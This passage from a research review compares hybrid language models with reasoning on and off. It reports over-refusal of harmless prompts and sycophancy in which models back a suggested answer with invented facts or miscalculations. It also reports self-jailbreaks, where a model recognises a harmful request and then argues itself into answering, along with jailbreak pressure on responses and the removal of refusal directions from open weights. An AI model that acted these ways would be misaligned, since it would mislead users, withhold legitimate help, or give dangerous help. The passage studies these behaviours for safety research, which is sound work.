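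Reasoning helped five of the six models, some of them by a large margin. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the clear exception, and it was also more sycophantic with reasoning when its original answer was wrong. The models gave in more often on questions of opinion, such as everyday moral dilemmas, which had no correct answer.

Reasoning can also make the remaining sycophancy harder to spot. Feng and colleagues found models supporting the suggested answer with calculation errors, invented facts or one-sided arguments, in text much like their ordinary reasoning in length, vocabulary and tone. They also estimated which answer each of the three open-weight models favoured at successive points in its reasoning. The preference shifted as the reasoning progressed, so the hint had not settled the outcome beforehand.

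None of these comparisons uses a hybrid model's own switch. Most of the models are also old, and o3-mini reasons internally regardless of the prompt. The result gives some reason to expect less sycophancy in reasoning mode, but the effect could be much larger or smaller in Qwen3 or Hermes 4.

Newer models still often give in to pressure while reasoning. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) applied several kinds of pressure to five models that handle images and text. In single-turn tests, the most effective kind produced sycophantic answers 57.9% of the time on average, compared with 45.1% for an appeal to authority. The study also scored the reasoning itself for sycophancy. Grok-4.2-Reasoning's rate fell from 37.1% in single-turn tests to 10.9% in longer conversations, while Mistral-Small-4's fell only from 61.4% to 56.7%. These figures don't measure how much reasoning reduces sycophancy.

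### Trusting the wrong source

Models can also defer to the documents and people they are asked to weigh up. *Trust, but Don't Verify* has the better design for this question, because it switched reasoning on and off in the same four hybrids: Qwen3 32B and three Claude 4.5 models. Each model read a workplace discussion in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as a company's customer retention, and then gave its own estimate. The researchers measured the influence of one source, an analyst, as follows:

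influence = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (analyst's figure − average of the other sources).

If the others average 80%, the analyst says 50% and the model answers 65%, the analyst's influence is 0.5. An influence of 0 means the model gave the others' average, and 1 means it gave the analyst's figure.

In some versions, the analyst's statistics were impossible. One confidence interval for a sample of 2,400 accounts ran from 74.97% to 75.03%, which is many times narrower than a sample of that size allows. In both modes, the analyst's influence on every model was almost the same with impossible statistics as with valid ones, differing by at most 0.03.

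Reasoning made Qwen3 32B more sensitive to whether an analyst's claim came with a method, but no better at checking the numbers. Adding a plausible method and valid statistics to a bare claim raised the analyst's influence on Qwen by 0.24 with reasoning on and 0.11 with it off, mainly because the bare claim had less influence with reasoning on. For the Claude models, the increase differed by 0.05 or less between the two modes.

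The models could often check these claims. When asked to review the retention claim by itself, Claude Opus 4.5 identified the impossible interval every time and Qwen3 32B did so 95% of the time. During the group discussion, they questioned it in their traces in only about 15% and 16% of cases, respectively, and even then they usually went on to endorse the analyst.

A system prompt helped some models more than others. *Trust, but Don't Verify* concludes that no instruction made the models properly selective, because those that trusted impossible statistics less also trusted valid ones less. That seems too harsh on Opus 4.5. When it was told to check whether the statistics were consistent, the analyst's influence fell from 0.67 to 0.43 for impossible statistics, but only from 0.68 to 0.63 for valid ones. The same instruction had little effect on Qwen3 32B, and a detailed checklist of errors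 to look for increased its trust in impossible statistics from 0.24 to 0.36.

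## Refusals in each mode

On RefusalBench, Nous Research's own test of willingness to answer, most hybrids refuse less with reasoning on. On other sets of prompts, turning reasoning on barely changes refusal rates, or raises them in some models and lowers them in others. Studies of political refusals in Chinese models mostly compare separate models, so they provide little evidence about the switch.

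### How RefusalBench works

Teknium and colleagues wrote 166 prompts by hand, covering 32 categories of request that leading models typically refuse. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each response was a refusal, and the final score was the average of five runs.

In 29 categories, the model earns a point for answering. In the other three, it earns a point for refusing. These are harm specific to minors, exploitation and human trafficking, and suicide and self-harm. For a single run:

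score = (ordinary prompts answered + inverted prompts refused) / 166.

The table gives the scores as percentages. The last column is the 95% margin of error for the difference, calculated as if each mode had answered a separate sample of 166 prompts.

| Model | Reasoning on | Reasoning off | Difference | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 4 405B | 57.1 | 43.2 | 13.9 | 10.7 |
| Hermes 4 70B | 59.5 | 49.0 | 10.5 | 10.7 |
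| Hermes 4 14B | 74.3 | 39.9 | 34.4 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34.3 | 15.3 | 19.0 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.2 | 23.4 | 18.8 | 9.9 |
| Cogito 405B | 15.4 | 12.1 | 3.3 | 7.4 |
| Cogito 70B | 15.3 | 13.3 | 2.0 | 7.5 |

For Hermes 4 405B, the calculation is:

margin = 1.96 × √[(0.571 × 0.429 + 0.432 × 0.568) / 166] ≈ 0.107.

Four of the seven differences are clearly larger than their margins. The difference for Hermes 4 70B is slightly smaller than its margin, and the two for Cogito could easily be due to chance. These margins are rough. A paired test would probably give smaller ones, because both modes received the same prompts five times, but accounting for the similarity between prompts in the same category would make them larger. An outside researcher could run the paired test on the published responses.

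The two 14-billion-parameter models started from the same base. Nous Research's training produced a score 16.5 points higher than Qwen's with reasoning off and 32.1 points higher with it on. The gap may be larger with reasoning on because most of the text in the Hermes training data came from reasoning examples, which moved the reasoning mode further from the base model's behavior.

DeepSeek's separate models show the opposite pattern. The reasoning model R1 scored 16.7 and the direct model V3 scored 28.1, a difference of 11.4 points with a margin of about 8.9. The two models were trained differently, so reasoning may not be why R1 refused more. But R1's score does show that a model can learn to reason at length and still refuse most of these prompts.

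### What the score can hide

A single score combines willingness to answer with willingness to refuse. Teknium and colleagues do not give the number of prompts in the three inverted categories, but an even spread would put it at about 16. Suppose two models had these results:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to the 150 ordinary prompts | 90 | 82 |
| Refusals of the 16 inverted prompts | 8 | 16 |
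| Points | 98 | 98 |
| Score | 59.0% | 59.0% |

Model A helps with half of the requests that even Nous Research wants a model to refuse, while Model B helps with none. This difference matters more than eight extra answers to ordinary prompts, yet both models get the same score. Reporting separate counts for the two kinds of request would make the difference visible.

Under the same assumption, the inverted prompts could explain at most 9.6 points of the difference between modes, which is how much the score would rise if reasoning changed all 16 from answers to refusals. The rest, at least 4.3 points for Hermes 4 405B, 9.4 for Qwen3-235B and 24.8 for Hermes 4 14B, would have to come from answering more of the ordinary prompts. Reasoning therefore very probably makes these models more willing to answer.

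A benchmark of biology prompts, also called *RefusalBench*, avoids the problem by using a measure known as Youden's J:

J = share of dangerous prompts refused − share of harmless prompts refused.

If the 150 ordinary prompts count as harmless, Model A has a J of 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10, and Model B has a J of 1.00 − 0.45 = 0.55. Nine real models refused at least 95% of the clearly dangerous biology prompts, but their refusal rates on harmless ones ranged from 3% for Grok 4.20 to 91% for Kimi K2.6.

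### Hermes 4.3

The difference between modes disappears in a later hybrid, Hermes 4.3 36B. Nous Research's model card reports scores of 72.3 with reasoning on and 74.6 with it off, a gap well within the margin of about 9.5 points for that comparison. Both scores are higher than Hermes 4 70B's, by about 26 points in direct mode and about 13 in reasoning mode.

The cause is unclear. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* describes the same basic recipe as Hermes 4, but with a different base model (from the Chinese company ByteDance), a larger training set and longer contexts. Any of these could have affected refusals. Still, the result shows that a hybrid can be very willing to answer in both modes.

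The model card gives the previous best score as 59.5, from Hermes 4 70B. Its table leaves out Hermes 4 14B, which had already scored 74.3 with reasoning on, so Hermes 4.3 improves on the best earlier score by only 0.3 points. The card also gives two scores for Cogito 405B without reasoning, 12.1 and 14.9, and the second would reduce Cogito's difference between modes to half a point.

Nous Research labels the scores in this table "% of Questions Answered". If the three categories are still inverted, as they were in the Hermes 4 report, that label is wrong. With 16 inverted prompts, the score could be up to 9.6 points above or below the share of prompts the model answered.

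### Other harmful prompts

In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found almost no difference between modes. They gave models 200 prompts in 14 categories of harm, taken from an existing safety test and from real conversations with chatbots. GPT-5.5 judged whether each response delivered what the user had asked for. Its judgments matched human labels on 95 of 100 responses. The table shows how often each model did not comply.

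| Model | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 67.0% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 61.5% | 63.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-5.3 | 88.5% | 87.5% |

A test with 200 prompts could miss a real difference of several points, but would almost certainly detect one of 19 points, like those for Qwen on RefusalBench. The type of prompt may explain the disagreement. A safety classifier had labelled all 200 prompts unsafe, whereas Nous Research chose categories that other companies' models tend to refuse, which may include more borderline requests. The two studies also tested different sizes of Qwen3 and classified responses differently. Li and colleagues counted a response as non-compliant if it offered a safe alternative to the requested material, which Nous Research's judge might not classify as a refusal. Running one Qwen model on both sets of prompts, with one judge,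 would help separate these explanations.

Reasoning can change how a model refuses even when it doesn't change how often it refuses. With reasoning on, the share of Qwen3-32B's refusals that gave no reason fell from 18.3% to 8.9%, and the share that appealed to ethics or harm rose from 75.4% to 82.9%. The model told users what they ought to do instead in 61% of refusals with reasoning on, compared with 48% with it off. The other three models did not show the same pattern, so it probably comes from Qwen3-32B's training.

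Gao and colleagues found that the effect of reasoning depended on model size. With reasoning on, medium-sized Qwen3 models refused more, while the smallest and largest models gave riskier responses. The largest model's RefusalBench scores fit this pattern, but Qwen3-14B's don't.

### How a trace can change the decision

In non-reasoning mode, a model's first few words usually commit it to refusing or answering. In reasoning mode, it can write hundreds of words first. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, showed that this reasoning trace affects whether the model refuses. When they fixed the trace and had four open-weight models write the final response repeatedly, the models varied much less in whether they refused. In models distilled from a larger reasoning model, small differences in the trace's opening sentence could completely determine the decision.

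Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found that most of the reasoning trace has little effect on whether a model refuses. They trained a simple classifier to predict refusal from a model's activations at the first token of the trace. Its accuracy was 76% to 88% across four models, with refusals and answers weighted equally. They also cut traces at different points and had the models answer from there. When they kept at least the first fifth of a trace, repeated responses nearly always had the same outcome, either refusal or an answer.

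These results are compatible if it is mainly the opening of the trace that affects whether the model refuses. For Hermes 4, the system prompt that turns reasoning on may affect that opening, because it includes an instruction to reach "a correct solution". A model that starts by looking for a solution may be less likely to refuse. But Qwen3's RefusalBench scores also rise with reasoning on, and it needs no such instruction to reason, so the prompt's wording cannot be the whole explanation.

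### Refusing harmless requests

If reasoning helps a model understand requests better, the model should refuse fewer harmless prompts and more harmful ones when it reasons. Ri and colleagues tested this with 2,885 harmless prompts, most of them chosen because they look harmful, and 2,500 harmful ones. They collected 32 responses to each prompt with reasoning and 32 without, used four classifiers to identify refusals, and recorded whether each model usually refused.

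The usual outcome was the same with and without reasoning for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the prompt set. Where the outcome changed, it mostly changed in one direction for each model. Reasoning made Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning more willing to answer both harmless and harmful prompts, and made GPT-OSS-20B more likely to refuse both, so none of the four improved on both sets. Only Qwen3-8B is a hybrid, so for the other three the researchers tested a direct mode that the developers had not designed.

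Over-refusal can depend more on the model than on the mode. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B refused 6.0% of the harmless prompts, while GPT-OSS-20B refused 44.9%. Qwen3-8B's low rate is less impressive because it also complied with 86.9% of the harmful prompts, many of which were written to get around safety training.

Reasoning doesn't always involve this trade-off. In tests by Kojic and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B answered more safe requests and fewer harmful ones with reasoning on. Qwen3.5-9B is newer than Qwen3-8B, and its developer may have trained it to use the trace better, but the two models were also tested on different prompts, which could also explain the different results. Neither result necessarily applies to other hybrids.

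### Political refusals in Chinese models

Chinese models often refuse to answer political questions or repeat the government's position. It is hard to tell how reasoning affects this, partly because some refusals come from the company that runs the model rather than from the weights.

*Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 refused 20 questions about company reports through its developer's own service but answered all 20 through another provider. Eight of the questions concerned the drinks company Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Six concerned Nintendo, whose report contains nothing politically sensitive. DeepSeek R1, which always reasons, and the later V3.1 and V3.2 refused the same five questions about Kweichow Moutai. All three ran on DeepSeek's own service, so a filter there could have produced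 the identical refusals.

*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that R1's responses to 100 questions on sensitive Chinese topics differed from those of a group of mostly Western models, but that responses from the version hosted by Amazon did not. Neither version stood out on questions about American politics.

Newer hybrids can be just as restrictive. In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests involving harmless claims but only 18% of those involving claims critical of China. Compliance fell by 55 percentage points for V4 Pro and 64 for Kimi K3, though Kimi's provider blocked 55 of the 200 China-critical prompts before the model could respond. Ten of the 19 models had drops of less than 10 points. The study gives one result per model, so it doesn't show whether the DeepSeek models would refuse less in their other mode.

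Comparisons of DeepSeek's separate models suggest that the reasoning model censors more:

- *R1dacted* (2025) tested V3 on 10,030 prompts that R1 censors, and V3 censored only 13.4% of them. But the researchers had selected the prompts because R1 censored them, so V3 was almost bound to look more open.
- *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) asked about Taiwan in Chinese and English. R1 scored 0 out of 10 in both languages, worse than DeepSeek's earlier chat model. In its traces, R1 wrote that it had to convey the One China principle accurately.

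The second result shows that a model can use its trace to work out how to follow the official line. Reasoning therefore doesn't necessarily loosen political restrictions, even if it makes some models more willing to answer other sensitive requests.

Reasoning models also tend to skip the trace on these topics. *Steering the CensorShip* (2025) found that two reasoning models skipped it for about 60% or more of politically sensitive prompts, but rarely for other prompts. Nearly all their refusals of sensitive prompts came without reasoning. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) found that 96% of R1's refusals also had no reasoning.

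Skipping the trace probably doesn't cause the refusals. When the researchers forced R1 to skip its reasoning on 100 harmless topics, it refused only three. More likely, R1 has learned both to skip the trace and to refuse when a topic is sensitive. The experiment doesn't show whether forcing R1 to reason about a sensitive topic would make it answer. The cause matters for hybrids because many of them turn reasoning off with an empty think block, which looks much like a skipped trace. If skipping the trace caused refusals, turning reasoning off might cause them too.

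None of these studies compares political refusals in the two modes of one hybrid model. A researcher could do this by running DeepSeek V3.1 on independent hardware, which would remove the company's filters, and asking the same questions with reasoning on and off. The comparison should also count answers that only repeat the official position, since a model can censor a topic without refusing.

### The dispute over neutral alignment

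Nous Research wants a model to follow its user's values rather than its developer's. At the launch of Hermes 4, it described the models as "unencumbered by censorship, and neutrally aligned". On the 14-billion-parameter model's card, it wrote that its models should be able to produce "the full range of human expression".

Teknium and colleagues criticise other models for what they call policy rigidity, which means putting company policy first even when a prompt is clearly fictional. In their examples, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 often reminded the user that they were AI systems or rewrote a request to fit their rules, while Hermes 4 more often played the requested role. Like the persona probes, these are selected examples, so they are weak evidence.

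The over-refusal results support Nous Research's position more strongly. Kimi K2.6 refused 91% of harmless biology prompts, and GPT-OSS-20B refused almost half of the harmless prompts from Ri and colleagues. At these rates, many people with legitimate questions would not get answers. The political refusals also show that the values a developer or provider builds in may serve a government more than the user. Someone who disagrees with those values has good reason to want a model that does not impose them.

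One objection is that a model can be willing to answer without being helpful. The RefusalBench judge checks only for refusals, so a useless or false answer to an ordinary prompt earns a full point, yet Nous Research presents a high score on its model cards as evidence of "being helpful". With reasoning off, its Hermes 4 405B scored 31 points higher than Cogito 405B on RefusalBench but 29 points lower on the open-ended requests of Arena-Hard.

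RefusalBench also doesn't measure whether a model follows its user's values. A school that uses a model as a tutor may want it to refuse many requests, and a neutrally aligned model should then do so. One could test this by adding system prompts that set different levels of caution and checking whether refusals change to match. A model that answered everything, whatever the system prompt, would do well on most of RefusalBench but fail this added test.

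Critics can also point to Grok 4.20, which refused at least 95% of clearly dangerous biology prompts and only 3% of harmless ones. At least in biology, a developer can greatly reduce over-refusal without making the model comply with dangerous requests.

Another objection is that a company can fix or withdraw a model it hosts if it discovers a problem, but it cannot recall open weights that people have already downloaded. The page for Hermes 4 14B showed 196,347 downloads in one month. If that model gives dangerous help, people can keep using it even after a corrected version is released.

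Nous Research's supporters can reply that users can remove refusals from open weights anyway. Yamaguchi and colleagues did this to reasoning models by removing directions in their activations that correspond to refusal, which made the models comply with harmful requests more often. But the method was less reliable than on models without reasoning, and it noticeably damaged the models' general abilities. Built-in refusals in open weights therefore still provide some protection, though it is weak.

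Nous Research has the better case on fiction, political analysis and ordinary research questions, where refusals have a clear downside and often prevent little harm. The objection about open weights is strongest for requests where a single good answer could contribute to serious, irreversible harm. Nous Research already accepts that some requests deserve a refusal, since it inverted the scoring for three categories of its own test, RefusalBench. The disagreement is about which other categories to add, and RefusalBench can't settle it because it doesn't measure how much harm an answer could do.

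## Harmful answers in each mode

In studies that switch reasoning on and off in the same Qwen3 weights, reasoning usually makes harmful answers more common, by about 2 to 11 percentage points. Two other hybrids, GLM-4.5-Air and the newer Qwen3.5-9B, gave fewer harmful answers with reasoning on. Whether reasoning increases or reduces harmful answers can also depend on how someone tries to get past a model's safety training.

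The harmful-answer rate, which many papers call the attack success rate, is the share of harmful requests that get an answer a judge rates unsafe. It can be much lower than the share of requests a model fails to refuse, because an answer that isn't a refusal may still contain nothing dangerous. In *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-8B 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests, and found that 41.4% of its reasoning-mode answers were harmful. Ri and colleagues also used 2,000 WildJailbreak prompts but counted every answer that was not a refusal, and got 85.7%. The choice of prompts matters even more, since the same measure gave 11.9% on a set of openly harmful requests. Comparisons between the two modes are therefore only safe within one study.

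### The same Qwen3 weights in both modes

Four studies report how often several sizes of Qwen3 give harmful answers. Mao and colleagues judged answers with Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* took its prompts from two standard safety tests, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, used SORRY-Bench and judged each answer by majority vote over nine runs of a safety classifier. Yang (2026), in *The Cost of Thinking*, combined openly harmful requests with four kinds of adversarial pressure, and counted an answer as harmful only if three language models agreed. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers, first with reasoning off and then on.

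| | Mao and colleagues | *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* | Li and colleagues | Yang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Disguised requests | Standard safety tests | SORRY-Bench | Open requests under pressure, average of four kinds |
| Judge | Llama Guard 3 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Qwen3Guard | Three models, unanimous |
| Qwen3-0.6B | – | 47.1 → 52.8 | – | 82.5 → 91.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | – | 31.7 → 40.8 | – | 46.0 → 49.9 |
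| Qwen3-4B | – | 16.4 → 18.9 | – | 12.7 → 20.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.4 → 41.4 | 18.3 → 20.0 | 8.8 → 11.5 | 6.1 → 13.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 32.3 → 35.6 | – | – | – |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | – | – | 6.5 → 9.3 | – |
| Qwen3-32B | 30.9 → 41.5 | – | 7.0 → 13.3 | – |

All 14 comparisons go in the same direction. They are not independent, since they reuse the same few models and some of the same prompts, but the results agree across four judges, so one judge's bias is unlikely to explain them. Some of the differences are small. With 2,000 prompts in each mode, each of Mao and colleagues' differences has a 95% margin of error of about 3 points, and the increase at 14 billion parameters is only just larger than that.

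Yang's rates probably exaggerate the difference between modes, because the judges seem to have graded reasoning traces along with answers. The example they were shown includes a trace. In Li and colleagues' results for three Qwen3 models and GLM-4.5-Air together, 9.3% of responses were unsafe with reasoning off. With reasoning on, 16.3% had an unsafe trace or an unsafe answer, but only 10.8% had an unsafe answer, so most of the increase came from responses where only the trace was unsafe. GLM-4.5-Air's rate of harmful answers fell from 14.9% to 9.1% with reasoning on.

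Reasoning leakage, which *Thinking Inertia* (2026) also documents, can hide part of the effect.

*You Shouldn't Have Asked*, by Li and colleagues (a different group), found almost no difference between the modes on 200 prompts, but that test could easily have missed a difference as large as the one found for Qwen3-8B.

### Does the effect depend on size?

Gao and colleagues found that the effect of reasoning varied with model size. They tested models on SafeRBench, a set of 1,128 harmful requests balanced across six subjects and three levels of severity. Turning reasoning on made answers from Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-235B riskier, but made those from mid-sized models safer. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how dangerous it was, and separately for how easily someone could carry it out. With reasoning on, Qwen3-235B scored 20.7 for danger and 51.0 for ease of execution after rescaling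 to 100, compared with 4.3 and 14.4 for Qwen3-32B.

Gao and colleagues attribute the result at the top of the range to an "always-help" tendency, suggesting that a more capable model can more easily supply a legitimate premise for a harmful request. Consistent with this, Qwen3-235B identified the user's intent early in its reasoning traces and then turned to a safer response in 71% of cases, compared with 88% to 93% for models with 8 to 32 billion parameters.

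But training could explain what looks like an effect of size, because the evidence at the largest size comes from one model, Qwen3-32B, which was trained differently from most of the others. Qwen trained all the Qwen3 models except Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-32B by distillation. Qwen3-32B had the largest increase in both Mao and colleagues' tests (10.6 points) and Li and colleagues' tests (6.3 points). Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has almost as many parameters but was trained by distillation, had an increase of only 2.8 points. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, because Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token.

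In these studies, reasoning did the least damage in mid-sized models, but only Gao and colleagues found that it reduced harmful answers at those sizes. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, the increase in harmful answers with reasoning on shrank from 9.1 points at 1.7 billion parameters to 1.7 points at 8 billion. In Mao and colleagues' tests, the increase was smallest at 14 billion.

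Differences in scoring might explain part of this disagreement. Suppose that without reasoning, a model gives 10 harmful answers, all at the highest danger level of 3, for a total of 30. With reasoning, it gives 14, all at level 2, for a total of 28. The average danger falls even though the number of harmful answers rises. Scoring the same saved answers both ways would show whether this happened.

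### Different kinds of pressure

In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li and colleagues compare ten models that they class as hybrids and show that the safer mode can depend on the type of attack. Some attacks work through the wording of the request, and others interfere with the response. Across all 32 models in the study, attacks on the response raised the rate of harmful answers by an average of 41.4 points without reasoning and 34.6 points with it, compared with 5.0 and 2.8 points for attacks through wording.

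When the pressure came through the request, the two modes compared much as they did without it. The Qwen3 models were less safe with reasoning on. On tests that included many known ways of disguising a request, GLM-4.5-Air, Seed-OSS-36B and the two GPT-OSS models were safer with reasoning. But when the pressure acted on the response, reasoning protected most models, including Qwen3. The most extreme case was GPT-OSS-120B, which gave harmful responses to 35.2% of one set of requests with reasoning off and to none with it on. (OpenAI did not design GPT-OSS to answer without reasoning, so its result with reasoning off may be unusually bad.)

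This pattern makes sense if a trace gives the model a chance to recover from a bad start. For nine models with reasoning on, under the strongest pressure on the response, the averages were:

- unsafe trace: 26.0% of responses
- unsafe answer: 16.6%
- unsafe trace, unsafe answer or both: 32.5%

Subtracting the second figure from the third shows that 15.9% of responses had an unsafe trace but a safe answer, which is about 61% of all responses with unsafe traces. A model that has to answer directly has less opportunity to correct itself.

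Even when the pressure comes through the request, the safer mode can vary with the kind of pressure. Reasoning raised Qwen3-1.7B's rate of harmful answers under three of Yang's four kinds, but lowered it from 75.6% to 55.2% under the other. A developer who tests only one kind could pick the wrong mode as the safer one.

### Reasoning past a warning

The most popular explanation for the harm is that a model recognises a dangerous request and then produces reasoning that justifies answering it. Mao and colleagues call this self-jailbreak. They divided each trace into three stages (noticing a risk, analysing it and choosing a response) and found that the first stage identified the request as harmful in nearly 80% of the unsafe cases they analysed. For DeepSeek-R1, the figure was 93.7%.

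In 59.0% of Qwen3-32B's self-jailbreaks, the justification was that a warning would be enough. Another 36.9% reinterpreted the request as harmless, for example as educational, and 4.2% followed from faulty logic. Two human experts checked 200 of the divided traces, and each judged over 90% of them correct. Yang similarly found that about a third of harmful responses were presented as educational.

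Yang also reports that about 80% of harmful responses contained language typical of refusals, and concludes that the models knew the requests were harmful. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the phrases counted as refusal language include "never", "is not" and "dangerous", which can appear in almost any detailed answer.

Many traces clearly contain self-jailbreaks, but it is less clear that these cause the harmful answers. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B gave harmful answers to 41.5% of prompts. If 80% of those answers followed a self-jailbreak, then about 33% of all prompts led to both a self-jailbreak and a harmful answer. Yet turning reasoning off lowered the harmful rate by only 10.6 points. Unless reasoning also prevented many harmful answers on other prompts, the model would have given harmful answers to most of those self-jailbreak prompts even with reasoning off.

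### More usable answers

Reasoning might also make a harmful answer more useful to the person asking. A model that plans its answer first could include steps it would otherwise leave out, as it does for harmless questions. In support of this, Gao and colleagues found that reasoning made Qwen3-235B's answers more dangerous and easier to carry out.

Length alone does not seem to be the reason. Across the study's 19 models, those that wrote longer and denser responses tended to give slightly safer answers, with a rank correlation of −0.53 between response complexity and answer risk. Yang found that harmful answers followed longer traces, but this could be because a refusal needs less planning than a full set of instructions.

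Unlike self-jailbreak, this explanation predicts that reasoning will raise severity scores without changing the refusal rate, because it assumes that reasoning only improves the answers a model was already going to give. A yes-or-no judge would detect a difference only if some of the direct answers had been too vague to count as harmful. This explanation cannot fully explain the results for Qwen3-8B, because Ri and colleagues found that the model also refused fewer harmful requests with reasoning on.

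### Time to see through a disguise

The main argument that reasoning should improve safety is that a model needs time to recognise a disguised request. *RAPO* (2026) measured how much of each reasoning trace dealt with safety. On one set of adversarial requests, safety reasoning made up 27.9% of the tokens in traces that led to a refusal and 15.7% in those that led to a harmful answer. As requests became more complex, the share of safety reasoning fell and harmful answers became more common. This fits the idea that models devote too little of their reasoning to safety when a request is well disguised. But the decision to refuse could also cause the extra safety reasoning, since a model that is about to refuse naturally writes more about why.

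Gao and colleagues' results have a similar limitation. Models whose traces more often recognised the user's intent gave much safer answers, with a correlation of −0.95. But the correlation is across different models, and better safety training could improve both the traces and the answers.

*The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) offers some experimental evidence on a different kind of harm. An instruction to prioritise profit made OpenAI's o4-mini about 20 points more permissive at low and default reasoning effort, but only 3 points more at high effort. Qwen3-235B resisted the instruction at every level of effort. The follow-up experiment had only about 420 trials across five models, and o4-mini's reasoning cannot be turned off.

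### How early the outcome is readable

In June 2026, Ri and colleagues described a simple classifier, or probe, that could often predict a refusal from the first token of the trace. This finding is in tension with the explanations above, which all assume that something important happens during the trace.

On prompts not used in training, the probe's AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95 across the four models. AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a higher refusal score to a randomly chosen refusal than to a randomly chosen answer, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

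A second probe, given only the text of the first token, did little better than chance, so the information that predicted the outcome was in the model's internal state rather than the first token. This signal was weak through most of the user's message and rose sharply near the end, just before the response began.

To measure how settled the outcome was at each point where they cut a trace, Ri and colleagues generated eight final answers from there. If a share q of those answers are refusals, the remaining uncertainty is:

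uncertainty = 4q(1 − q).

This measure is 0 if all the answers agree and 1 if half are refusals. After the first fifth of the trace, the average was already below 0.2, about what a 95 to 5 split would give. Eight answers decided by coin flips would average 0.875.

A model can still change its decision even when its uncertainty is low. It could consistently refuse after a fifth of its trace and consistently answer after the whole of it. The averages show some sign of this, since most of the models became more willing to answer as Ri and colleagues kept more of the trace. Forcing the models to reason beyond their natural stopping point made little further difference.

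A more direct test examined the points where a reasoning trace switches between leaning towards refusing and leaning towards answering. Three language models labelled each sentence as leaning one way, leaning the other, or neutral. Only 15% to 34% of traces contained a switch. For each switch, the researchers generated 100 answers from just before it and 100 from just after it. Between 71% and 92% of the switches had no statistically significant effect. About three quarters occurred when at least 95% of the answers already had the same outcome.

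Ri and colleagues provide the best available check on self-jailbreak, a switch from recognising harm to deciding to answer. Qwen3-8B averaged 1.2 switches per trace, but only about one switch per ten traces changed the outcome significantly. That rate might explain a gap of a few points between the modes, but not most of the harmful answers. The comparison is rough because the data included harmless requests and switches in both directions.

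### What this means for deliberation

Much of the safety discussion in these models' traces seems to justify a decision that the model was already likely to make. The findings count against the claim that current models use their traces mainly to deliberate about safety, because in that case the outcome should be hard to predict at the start and arguments in the trace should often change it.

The trace may still affect the outcome even though the probe can often predict it. Many harmful requests are obvious, and a model can reasonably settle on a refusal as soon as it has read them. The probe was also wrong about 12% to 24% of the time, weighting refusals and answers equally, and deliberation could matter most in those cases. Real deliberation seems to be rare but possible. When a switch did have a significant effect, it moved the outcome in the direction the text suggested 87% to 98% of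 the time.

The opening of the reasoning trace may be the part most likely to affect whether an answer is harmful, as Yamaguchi and colleagues' results also suggest. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) found that, in models that read both images and text, intervening in the first few steps of reasoning lowered the rate of harmful answers more than suppressing or shortening the trace did.

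The two modes could also differ if the model decides early whether to answer. Turning reasoning on could make it more inclined to answer from the start, without a long justification, for example because most of its training examples with traces ended in a solution. None of the four Qwen3 comparisons tests this directly.

### Newer models

Results for newer hybrids are mixed on whether reasoning makes a model safer. Reasoning made Qwen3.5-9B safer in the tests by Kojic and colleagues, but it made the smaller Qwen3.5-4B less safe, by about 20 points, on the harder image-and-text requests from Wang and colleagues. Model size, prompts and judge all differed between the two results, so we can't tell which of these explains the disagreement.

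*TrustMI* (2026) suggests that early influences on Qwen3.5-9B persist through its reasoning. The researchers changed the model's internal state while it read the user's message, but not while it wrote its reasoning trace, to alter how far it trusted the user. Stronger shifts towards trust still made it refuse fewer harmful tasks and complete more of them. Reasoning did reduce the damage to the model's ordinary abilities, as a shift away from trust lowered its score on harmless tasks by 14.6 points with reasoning off but only 5.0 with it on.

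*HireWatch* (2026) tested whether models would follow US employment law when the context pushed them to break it. When the pressure came from a company policy memo, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the law more often at low reasoning effort than with reasoning off. Claude Sonnet 4.6's average violation rate also rose, from 14.5% with reasoning off to 17.3% at low effort and 22.8% at high effort, but the increase from off to low could be due to chance. When the prompt gave only the context of the job, all three models had low violation rates at every setting. At every level of effort, Qwen3-235B also resisted an instruction to prioritise profit.

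Training can matter more than the mode. When the pressure came through the request, Li and colleagues rated 10.2% of the original Qwen3-30B-A3B's reasoning-mode answers unsafe, but only 1.6% of those from the separate reasoning model that Qwen released three months later. Both reason before answering, so the difference must come from something else in how Qwen trained them. A reasoning model can also be less safe than its direct counterpart. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* reports harmful-answer rates on SORRY-Bench of 7.6% for the reasoning version of Olmo 3 and 3.9% for the direct version. Both versions started from the same base model, but their training data and objectives differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

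### Separating the explanations

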